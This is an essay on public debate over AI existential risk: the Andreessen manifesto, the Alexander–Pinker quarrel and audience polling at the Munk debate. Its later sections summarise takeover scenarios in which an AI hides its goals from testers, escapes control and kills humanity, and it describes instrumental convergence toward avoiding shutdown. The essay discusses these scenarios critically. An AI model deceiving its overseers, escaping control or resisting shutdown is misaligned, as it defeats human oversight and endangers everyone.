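# Public Debate Between AI-Risk Critics and Technology Optimists, and Whether It Backfires

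## What is the dispute, and what would count as backfiring?

People disagree publicly about how fast to build artificial intelligence, and whether to build its most powerful forms at all. Some researchers, campaigners and company heads warn that advanced AI could cause civilisation-scale harm, because people lose control of it or because someone misuses it. Others, many of them investors and executives, regard technology as the main reason human life has improved and expect AI to continue that improvement. There is also a dispute about the warnings themselves, which some commentators, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, consider counterproductive.

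### The optimist's case and the warning

Technology optimism is the view that technological progress has been strongly good for people and will probably remain so, with its problems solvable along the way. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defends an unusually pure version in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. He cites the Green Revolution as the solution to starvation, indoor heating as the solution to cold, and vaccines as the solution to pandemics, and he presents AI as the next step, a "universal problem solver". If AI can prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, he argues, then slowing it down costs lives, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder".

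In a section near the end headed "The Enemy", Andreessen lists the names under which he believes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology has run for sixty years. "Existential risk" comes first, before sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but a few paragraphs later he says the people who hold those ideas suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still promotes the text. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), an episode in which the two men discuss the manifesto.

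Many optimists are milder than this. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith separates the expectation that progress will continue from the expectation that it will do good. He accepts both with reservations. He thinks discoveries have probably become more expensive to find, and that technology usually, but not always, makes life better for most people. A person can hold that view and still want a good deal of regulation.

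The best-known statement of the warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show experts who took them seriously how many others did too. The statement doesn't give a probability or date for extinction, explain how it would happen or propose a policy, which is probably part of why so many people could sign it.

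Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that covers human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. A pandemic designed with AI's help that killed tens of millions of people before societies recovered would be catastrophic but not existential. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They adapted the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher numbers.

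The manifesto and the statement differ on whether the historical record applies to AI. Andreessen's examples are all problems that people survived and then fixed. The critics reply that a machine more capable than its makers might leave nobody able to fix anything, so past recoveries are weak evidence about it. Andreessen answers this style of reasoning by arguing that caution has victims too. He blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale. Each side therefore thinks the other's mistake would kill people, which partly explains why the exchanges are so heated.

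### Who is arguing

By September 2026 the news agency AFP had published a guide to the regular participants in the debate, which ran as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The critics, meaning those who challenge optimistic accounts of AI by warning of catastrophe, are a mixed group. AFP counts Hinton and Bengio among them, along with the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems. It also includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so builds the kind of system he warns about, which opponents call hypocritical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, is the furthest from the industry and has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that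 groups worried about rogue AI have also been recruiting people outside this circle, including video makers whose usual subjects are romance novels, climate change and tech tips.

On the other side, AFP places Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI runs. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) opens with a summary in which Amodei warns that AI could wipe out humanity and Huang calls that nonsense. The critics often point out that these defenders of AI profit from its growth. The defenders, in turn, accuse the critics of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

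Sceptics of the warning are not necessarily defending an industry. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years dismissed their warnings of existential danger as overblown, as the AFP guide on eNCA notes. Other sceptics, many of them academics, study harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, and have little in common with Andreessen. In Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), the reporter observed that those who want a pause and those who oppose any limit agree that AI is vastly powerful, and that this other camp dismisses both as "AI hype". *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, likewise describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. An extinction warning can therefore backfire without turning listeners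 into optimists, because those it repels may decide instead that the whole subject is marketing.

"Doomer" is a label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction. TechTarget found that it is more often an insult than a self-description. People who use the word don't agree on how pessimistic someone must be to count as one. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on a question-and-answer site about AI safety, separates the belief that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice from the belief that it is highly probable. Many heads of AI companies hold the weaker belief and Yudkowsky holds the stronger one, but AFP's heading "The doomers" covers both. In *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer had assumed that the word meant a probability above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions.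 The post's main objection is that a label turns a belief, which evidence can change, into membership of a tribe. It proposes "AI pessimist" instead. People who still say "doomer" sometimes reply that the group has never settled on another name for itself.

### Six things people call backfiring

A warning about AI backfires most clearly when it leaves a listener believing AI is safer than they had thought. Psychologists use the term "backfire effect" more narrowly, for a correction that strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken.

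Polarisation is different because it can happen without changing average opinion. If a campaign made the supporters of one party ten points more worried about AI and the supporters of an equally large party ten points less worried, a national poll would show no change, but a law that needed votes from both parties would be harder to pass. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), by Luke Thorburn of King's College London and others, argues that when people sort themselves into exclusive camps, they lose "surprising validators", the members of one camp who can vouch for an idea from the other. It cites climate change and Covid-19 as cases where such division damaged the collective response. The paper describes a split between researchers who study present harms and researchers who worry about uncontrollable AI, but the mechanism would apply equally to political parties.

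A speaker can also lose credibility. A critic who names a date and misses it may find it harder to convince people the next time, even those who accepted the argument at first. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that in 2025 Sacks declared "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across most intellectual work, had been harmful and was "effectively proven wrong". AI has advanced a long way since, and their verdict looks premature. Both officials opposed the critics from the start, so their remarks can't show whether the critics have lost anyone's trust.

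A campaign can also backfire through counter-mobilisation, the organised opposition it provokes. AFP reports that Andreessen and his allies lavishly fund political committees that support pro-AI lawmakers in both American parties, and that Anthropic is leading an effort to match them. It is unclear how much of this spending the critics provoked, since an industry facing regulation has reasons to spend on politics regardless of who warns about extinction or what tone they use.

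Researchers who work on present harms make another complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention and funding away from people AI is hurting now. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* sets out this charge at length and notes that the other side sometimes disputes that the imbalance exists. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said when the statement came out that governments and industry had to address both immediate risks and the threat to human existence. The disagreement turns partly on salience, which is how important people rank an issue against others, rather than how worried they say they are when asked. A voter may tell a pollster that extinction frightens them and never think of it on election day. Worry about one danger can rise without reducing worry about another, but moving one issue up a ranking pushes another down, and giving one issue a larger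 share of a research budget leaves a smaller share for the rest.

Finally, people may believe the warning and give up. In NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, the reporter asks an interviewee why he is smiling about the danger, and he answers, "because there's nothing we can do about it". This is an awkward success for a campaigner, because the person accepts the danger but has lost the will to act. One man's remark cannot show how common the reaction is, or that a warning produced it.

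Technology optimists are also accused of backfiring. The day after the manifesto appeared, Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful case if he had stopped before the list of enemies, and that he "may have just done his team a disservice". The columnist did not measure this. Most accusations of backfiring, against either side, likewise come from someone who dislikes a message and infers that it must have failed.

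### Backfire and the tone penalty

To test such a claim one has to choose an outcome, score it so that a higher number is what the speaker wanted, and compare two situations:

effect of a message = average outcome with the message − average outcome without it

A message backfires when this difference is negative. The tone penalty needs another comparison, between two messages that make the same argument:

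tone difference = average outcome of the hostile version − average outcome of the civil version

When that number is negative, hostility has cost the speaker some persuasion, and the shortfall is the tone penalty.

An invented example shows how a message can carry a tone penalty with or without backfiring. Suppose that 40% of people who hear nothing believe that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, compared with 50% of those who hear a civil argument and 45% of those who hear a hostile version of it. The hostile version carries a tone penalty of five points, but it has not backfired, because belief is still five points higher than among people who hear nothing. If 48% of those who hear nothing believed in the risk and the other figures stayed the same, the tone penalty would still be five points, but the hostile version would have backfired by three. An experiment that compares hostile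 and civil messages without including a group that hears nothing cannot distinguish between these two cases.

These averages are per listener, so they don't account for audience size. If the civil argument in the first version of the example reaches 1,000 people, it wins over 100 of them. If the hostile one draws 3,000 because people enjoy a fight, it wins over 150, even though it persuades a smaller share of them. Whether a speech backfires also depends on which outcome is measured. The same hostile speech could raise belief in the risk but lower trust in the speaker, so two observers using different measures could disagree about whether it backfired and both be right.

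An average can also hide people who moved the other way. If four-fifths of an audience become ten points more worried and the rest become ten points less worried, the average rises by six points and the event looks like a success. Kestin and Soares found a similar pattern when they surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean estimate of existential risk rose by six percentage points. It rose by twelve points among those who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, but fell by four among the ten who called themselves experts.

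That fall is weak evidence. It comes from only two of the ten experts, with the other eight unchanged, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative. They also had no control group, so each person's earlier answer has to stand in for what that person would have said without the event. The two experts may have been persuaded by the counterarguments that Kestin, as moderator, put to Soares on stage, which the paper suggests experts were better placed to take in. That would be different from the warning itself driving them away.

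## What happened when Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a debate?

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker argued publicly over whether AI might kill everyone. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is a substantial chance that it will. He co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written several books on human progress, considers most such scenarios preposterous and thinks spreading them may do harm. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate on stage, but Pinker refused, and they published long letters and essays to each other instead. They also disagreed about whether public debates help anyone find the truth and whether warnings of doom defeat their own purpose.

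### Pinker's case against doom talk

Long before the quarrel, Pinker expressed scepticism about AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a defence of reason, science and the progress they have brought. In a newspaper article that accompanied the book, he gave three reasons why "moaning about doom" does damage. Freitas-Groff, who admired Pinker and also took the risk from AI seriously, answered each of them in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*

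Pinker's first reason was that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. His examples included the Cold War nuclear arms race and the Iraq war. In this kind of backfire, the audience fully believes the warning and responds dangerously. Freitas-Groff replied that the nuclear example doesn't fit, because Pinker himself regards nuclear weapons as a serious problem and presumably wants people to discuss them. He argued that stirring up fear of one hostile country may start an arms race, while talk of gradual disarmament should not, and that speakers could make a similar distinction about AI. That seems right, but it means the danger of a false alarm depends heavily on what the critics recommend. If the threat turns out to be imaginary, a warning that led to a military strike will have done far more harm than one that led to more safety testing.

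Pinker also argued that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He wrote that people are bad at judging small probabilities and imagine scenarios instead, so a science fiction plot can worry them as much as a genuine hazard. Freitas-Groff thought this argument assumed its conclusion, since people should spend resources on AI if and only if the risk is serious. Pinker's conclusion does require both that attention is scarce and that AI catastrophe isn't a genuine hazard. Someone who accepts the scarcity but fears AI would conclude that people should worry less about something else.

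The remaining reason was fatalism. Pinker argued in the book that people who think humanity is doomed anyway have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. He accused writers on technological risk of ignoring the psychological effects of "the drumbeat of doom", and cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and that people therefore had to concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. Torres (2018), in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, quoted the passage at length and attacked it, beginning with the drumbeat phrase, which Torres called misleading.

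The survey is weak evidence for so large a claim. It found gloom and self-absorption in the same people at the same time, which doesn't show that one caused the other, let alone that writers on risk caused either. Pinker also gave no figure in that passage for the more hopeful respondents. If most of them agreed with the statement too, the survey doesn't link pessimism to self-absorption. Freitas-Groff still shared the worry to some degree. He had seen a few people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, neglect ordinary decencies because they were supposedly busy with the long term.

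His broader defence was that the people Pinker was attacking mostly agreed with him about tone. When Freitas-Groff suggested the previous summer that AI safety researchers should spread more awareness of the risk, he met strong resistance from researchers who thought hyperbole could do great harm. That was a reasonable description of the field in 2018, but it would be harder to defend now that Yudkowsky and Soares have published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

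### The politer argument of 2022

Four years before the quarrel with Alexander, Pinker had a friendly argument about AI with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published both sides on his blog. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) says the argument began with whether language models such as GPT-3 would keep getting more capable as companies made them bigger, and whether that should frighten anyone.

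Pinker doubted that "general intelligence" means anything when applied to machines. He defined intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Nobody expects the best automatic driver, for example, to be a good babysitter. On this view, a "superintelligence" that is better at everything is a fantasy, and the future holds only "better and better gadgets". Aaronson answered with a thought experiment in which a computer simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, the simulation would find special relativity in hours. Together with similar copies of other brilliant people, it would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, and Aaronson thought that was enough to call it superintelligence. Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance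 did not extend to world politics, and that a faster thinker would still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials to produce data.

In a second round the following month, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. Anyone can define those powers and would recognise them, he argued, but that doesn't mean a body could have them. Aaronson replied that this was a new position. He had understood Pinker to be saying that superintelligence made no sense, but now Pinker seemed to be saying that it made sense but nobody could build it. If so, Aaronson asked, why should the human brain be anywhere near the physical limit, when the width of the birth canal and a tight energy supply had kept it small? Neither man changed the other's mind, but their disagreement became narrower and clearer, and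 they stayed on good terms.

Pinker gave another reason to think that talk of superintelligence does harm. He wrote that he favoured safety but feared that the "dazzling intellectual capital" going into it would be wasted if the work started from a vague idea of intelligence. That would make it easier to miss what he saw as the real dangers, including mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and systems built to deceive. Unlike the worry about public anxiety, this one is about safety researchers being misled.

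Some readers thought Pinker was the one who had misunderstood. A self-described "huge fan" was "surprised and saddened" to find him unfamiliar with the critics' basic concepts. The comment appeared under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), a copy of the exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI critics write. Pinker had mocked the idea that a machine would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". The critics actually argue that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if it has no desire to dominate. They call this instrumental convergence. The reader was complaining about the substance of Pinker's argument, not his manners.

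### The challenge and the refusal

By September 2026 the public argument had become much angrier. On 10 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks AI is already doing harm, complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. Ten days later Alexander lost patience with some of Pinker's social media posts. "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," he wrote on X, and offered to debate Pinker anywhere, at any time.

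In another post the same day, he accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that critics feared AI only because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that they deserved to be laughed out of the room.

Pinker (2026) declined the debate on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. The online magazine Quillette published the letter under the claim that the dangers of AI are real "but doomerism may be counterproductive". Pinker joked that he had been challenged to a duel and would fire into the ground. He wrote that Alexander wanted a formal debate with an audience vote, and he recalled in a later essay that money was to be at stake. He called such events "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", meaning that they entertain people without helping them find out what is true.

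Pinker gave four reasons for this. A staged debate reduces a complicated issue to two positions and rewards "zingers and gotchas". It also engages what he called the psychology of dominance, so that people pay attention to who is on top. Finally, the result depends on who turns up, which makes an audience vote a poor basis for a bet. If people must settle an argument by betting, he wrote, they should bet on predictions that someone can check.

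Pinker's evidence was one debate in which he and the science writer Matt Ridley faced Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, and he says that observers didn't find the debate edifying. His dislike of the format carries some weight because he won, but a single debate is only anecdotal evidence.

The complaint about two positions applies especially to this quarrel. Both men think AI can do serious damage and want it made safer, so a motion for or against "AI doom" would have hidden most of what they agree on. The other objections show that a debate is a bad way for two experts to settle a question, but not that it is a bad way for newcomers to hear about one. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, which was also a kind of contest, newcomers' views shifted most. Surveys would be needed to tell whether audiences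 learn something from debates or just pick a winner, and neither man cited any.

Pinker also apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He stood by the word "preposterous", but said that he was attacking ideas and that Alexander was taking it personally. He wrote that he had never criticised Alexander or publicly disagreed with him, which isn't quite right, since he had disagreed with Alexander civilly and by name in the exchange on Aaronson's blog. There he had asked whether Alexander was right that bigger models would stop making the blunders of smaller ones, and had answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it".

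Criticizing a community also blurs the line between criticizing an idea and criticizing a person. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker says that discussions of the AI threat are "unmoored" from several sciences, and that the people having them share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He named no individual, but somebody like Alexander, who has spent years in both movements, could reasonably feel that the passage was about him.

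### What Alexander wanted from a stage

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He began by conceding the main point, that debates in person are "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking", but said he had proposed one because California doesn't allow duels, not to seek truth. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said it would be "viscerally satisfying" to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage, ask "Really?" after each sentence, and watch him squirm.

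Much of this is comedy, but it contains the serious claim that a famous intellectual who tells large audiences not to worry should have to defend what he said in front of someone who will push back. A live debate has one advantage over a letter here, because the audience can see a speaker skip an awkward question. Someone answering a ten-thousand-word letter can choose which parts to answer, and few readers will check.

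However, wanting to watch someone squirm is different from wanting an answer. Alexander's challenge was clearly combative framing, which presents a disagreement as a contest with an opponent to be beaten, shamed or exposed. His letter also showed that he didn't need a live debate to hold Pinker to his words. It listed three of Pinker's predictions with links and dates, which most people couldn't do while speaking.

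The predictions came from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and Alexander argued that each time Pinker had found it implausible that AI would become much more intelligent. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would escape the simple errors of GPT-3, which couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one. In 2023 he noted that current systems couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models stopped making such mistakes, and by the time of the letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

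Pinker was wrong about this, and the error matters because he had cited the blunders as a sign that the method itself lacked something. His broader theory holds up better. He had said in 2022 that even a model without the blunders wouldn't show that general intelligence exists, and that science can advance only as fast as its experiments. Navier–Stokes doesn't test the claim about experiments, because a mathematical proof doesn't require any.

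Alexander argued against the theory itself from common sense. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass human intelligence. Progress will eventually level off, he argued, but nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He added that researchers have found a general factor of ability within and across several animal species, and that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. Pinker had addressed the human version of this argument in 2022. He accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but compares the combined score to a pentathlon result, which doesn't explain how a body works and can't be extrapolated to a "superathlete".

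That may be true, but the risk hardly depends on whether one underlying thing called intelligence exists. If whatever the companies add to each new model improves most abilities together, people will face machines that are better than they are at many things at once.

Alexander's anger at Pinker was new. In an older essay, "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", quoted in Stafforini's *Steven Pinker*, he had addressed readers who said they had lost all respect for Pinker because of "all that stupid stuff about AI". He told them that respect was the wrong thing to think about, and that they should treat Pinker as a "black box" that sometimes produces ideas, keeping the good ones and throwing away the rest. By that standard, the failed predictions are a reason to discount Pinker's next forecast about AI, but they have no bearing on his honour.

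Nine days later, Alexander moved on from Pinker and published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which argues against people who think warnings about AI risk are a marketing scheme.

### Pinker's second answer, and the meaning of 30%

On 23 November Pinker (2026) replied with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that Quillette lists as a 52-minute read. He used Alexander's "Really? Really?" as the heading of the first part and directed it at "AI 2027". In the ending he quotes, an AI pretends to be safe, cures most diseases, and then releases biological weapons in the world's major cities because people have got in its way. Drones then kill the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and adds that this makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

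Pinker then jokes about the date. He says Alexander hasn't given one for extinction, but "AI 2027" called 2027 its most likely year, and 2027 was about six weeks away. The passage at the head of Pinker's essay puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 must refer to an earlier event in the story, though a quick reader could take it as a forecast that everyone will die next year. 网易's Chinese version of the essay, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?", 2026), made that mistake and told readers that 2027 was the most likely year for extinction. A published date can evidently damage critics' credibility even before it passes, when other people attach it to the wrong event.

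The essay's main argument against Alexander's odds is a chain of conditions. For AI to exterminate humanity, Pinker argues, someone must first build a superhuman AI that can invent the necessary weapons. The AI must adopt the killing of every human being as a goal, or as a step towards one. It must hide this from the engineers who test it, and escape their control. It must get the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines. It must overcome governments, armies, health services and other AIs, and it must carry out the whole plan without a serious mistake. Six conditions with an equal chance of holding would each need a probability of about 82% to give a total of 30%:

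0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.30

The arithmetic is correct, and it is fair to ask anyone who says 30% which of these steps they consider nearly certain. But it is weaker as a proof that 30% is too high, because each figure has to be the chance of that step given the earlier ones. An AI that can invent such weapons and has fooled its makers is far more dangerous than a typical AI, so the later steps may be quite likely once the earlier ones have happened.

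The person drawing the chain also chooses the number of steps. If Pinker had divided the same story into twelve steps, each would have needed a probability of about 90%, and the total would have looked even less believable although nothing about the world had changed.

People could also die out in more than one way. Pinker himself recounts a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares in which an AI's factories give off so much heat that the oceans boil. People die as a side effect, so the AI doesn't need to make or hide a plan to kill them. A full estimate would have to add up the probabilities of the different routes, as well as multiply the probabilities of the steps along one of them.

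Pinker also objects to giving such numbers at all, calling them "moods with decimal points". A 30% chance of rain has a definite meaning because a forecaster who often gives that figure can check how often it rained on those days. Nobody can keep a record like that for human extinction. Alexander's figure expresses how strongly he believes something, and he could be well calibrated on elections and still be badly wrong about extinction. But a number lets other people see exactly what they are disagreeing with, unlike a phrase such as "a real possibility". Pinker himself couldn't have worked out the 82% in his own chain without a figure to start from.

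Much of Pinker's ridicule is aimed at scenarios that Alexander didn't write. He describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, and Yudkowsky's self-copying machines that ride the jet stream into people's blood. He also reports that Yudkowsky wants governments to be ready to bomb rogue data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. That proposal is the closest thing in the AI debate to the catastrophic false alarm Pinker warned about in 2018. It must look insane to Pinker, though it may look prudent to someone who puts the chance of extinction above 90%, as he says the leaders of Yudkowsky's institute have done. Alexander puts the chance much lower than they do, but because he shares their label, he ends up answering for the bombing proposal too.

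### How readers took it

Nobody surveyed readers before or after they read these letters, so there is no way to know whether the exchange made them more worried about AI, made them less worried, or put them off both writers. Some people chose to write about their reactions, but most of them already knew the writers or the subject.

Alexander says that podcasters and debating societies flooded his inbox with offers to host the debate, and he compares the effect of a debate challenge on online media to that of bait on sharks. Pinker also mentions that many people were eager to put on the "spectacle". This enthusiasm is evidence only of what organisers expect to sell.

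*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), published on 27 November, was the most detailed review, though it was written as a joke. Hollis Robbins judged the two men in the voice of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest and despised the state. Pinker wins by two and a half points to one. He gains a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism and loses half of it for taking fifty pages to do so. Alexander gets his only point for defending calculation "as such". Robbins's Rand complains that the men agree on nearly everything practical, since both think AI is dangerous, both want it regulated and neither wants a ban. This slightly overstates their agreement, because she also reports that Alexander would turn to a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research on controlling them fell short.

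She writes more bluntly that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are quarrelling about. If her guess is right, the critics could be at a disadvantage if calm people seem more credible, though listeners might also take fear as a sign of sincerity. Alexander's letter reads as angry and rather funny, not especially frightened. One of Robbins's readers replied, "Pithy. Both pithed", which suggests that at least one person enjoyed seeing both men criticised and felt no need to pick a side.

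On the same day, Pinker appeared on the podcast of Michael Shermer, who runs Skeptic magazine, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The programme lists no opposing guest. Pinker had objected to debates partly because their audiences are self-selected, but the readers of his writing in Quillette and of Alexander's on Astral Codex Ten are just as self-selected. In a debate, each side's admirers at least hear the other speaker.

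The one reported change of mind from Pinker's side of the argument came from private emails. The commentator Richard Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker about intelligence and AI, and said that this and his talks with the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit". Hanania knew both sceptics personally and had already written an article on why extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. The emails therefore seem to have strengthened a view he already leaned towards, which is easier than reversing someone's view.

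Pinker's opponents had argued among themselves about tone years earlier. In 2018, Torres published a long, severe critique of *Enlightenment Now*, saying that much of the chapter on existential threats attacked straw men and that it used at least two quotations "completely" out of context. Several effective altruists on their forum agreed that the chapter was poor but disliked the critique. One wanted something short and temperate that people could show to Pinker, whom he regarded as a likely ally. Another admired the work Torres had put into tracing the quotations and recommended the essay as a collection of answers to common fallacies. But he thought it wasn't charitable or warm enough to work as public communication, and suggested inviting Pinker onto a friendly podcast.

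These readers were predicting that the tone would put other people off, though it hadn't put them off themselves. Most claims about tone are made this way. Later events give their prediction a little support. In January 2019 Torres published a harsher attack in Salon, calling the book a "fake Enlightenment" and hinting that Pinker might have concealed errors on purpose. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, called the article "pugnacious", remarked that Torres seemed to have a grudge against the New Atheists, and gave Pinker space to reply. The accusation of bad faith had made Torres's own motives part of the story. But a blogger who liked Pinker might have found some other reason to dismiss a gentler article.

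Harshness didn't always alienate the audience. In 2023, a Marginal Revolution blogger posted Pinker's attack on the AI-risk community and introduced it with "He is harsh, but my view is not far from his". The blogger seems to have slightly disliked the tone but agreed anyway.

Pinker is the only member of the audience whose views are on record throughout, and he kept his position after both exchanges. Aaronson argued with him warmly in 2022, much as the forum readers had recommended, and Pinker replied at length. When Alexander called him dishonourable in 2026, Pinker wrote an even longer reply.

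## Do audiences change their minds when they watch AI risk debated?

Some people change their minds, but most leave with the view they brought. Alexander and Pinker never appeared on stage together, so nobody could poll their audience, but organisers and researchers have questioned audiences at a few other events about AI risk. The sceptics gained a little support at the most famous of these, and the critic did at a Harvard book talk. How much either result means depends on who answered and what the organisers asked.

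### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which well-known people debate a motion and the audience votes before and after. On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the event sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto.

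Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When asked whether the debate might change their minds, 92% said yes, which the moderator called extraordinary.

The closing vote is less certain. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that support had fallen to 61% at the end of the recording, but that the voting system had broken down that night and the organisers had asked people to vote by email instead. They later posted a result of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing and a win for the sceptics. Some accounts, including Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, put the sceptics' gain at four points, possibly because of rounding.

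Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3 percent was the net change, and more people may have switched, since moves in opposite directions cancel out. Even if the same people voted both times, support could have fallen from 67% to 64% with anywhere from 3% to 69% of them switching sides.

The two votes probably didn't include all the same people, because some of the audience will have ignored the email. Nobody has published the number of replies. Suppose no one changed their mind, but 40% of the motion's opponents replied and only 35% of its supporters did. The closing vote would then have been 64% to 36%, which is the result the organisers posted.

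The real shift could also have been larger. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people sitting behind the stage and got almost a tie. He thought the moderator couldn't see a clear majority in the hall either. But those few seats are a poor sample, and there is no count of them from before the debate.

People who watched have offered several explanations for the sceptics' gain. Von Wendt, who sides firmly with the critics, suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger made LeCun look moderate. LeCun accepted that machines could surpass people but said that nobody would be foolish enough to build an unsafe one. Von Wendt also thought that newcomers could grasp "people have always been afraid of technology" more easily than an argument about the goals of machines. One of his readers thought the audience had simply liked Mitchell's confidence. A sceptic on another forum blamed Tegmark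 for appealing to authority and for repeatedly asking his opponents for probabilities, which can annoy people who aren't used to it. Others noticed that the critics hardly answered Mitchell's charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

Any of these explanations may be right, but the change is so small that it may not have happened. The explanation each viewer gives also tends to match what they already thought of the speakers.

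The wording of the motion also makes the vote hard to interpret. LeCun argued that AI posed no existential threat because engineers would make it safe, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that engineers would make it safe. A listener who came to share LeCun's confidence in engineers could switch to opposing the motion while still believing that a careless company might build something lethal. That switch would count as a loss for the critics even if the listener supported every safety measure the critics want.

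### Why the smaller side tends to gain

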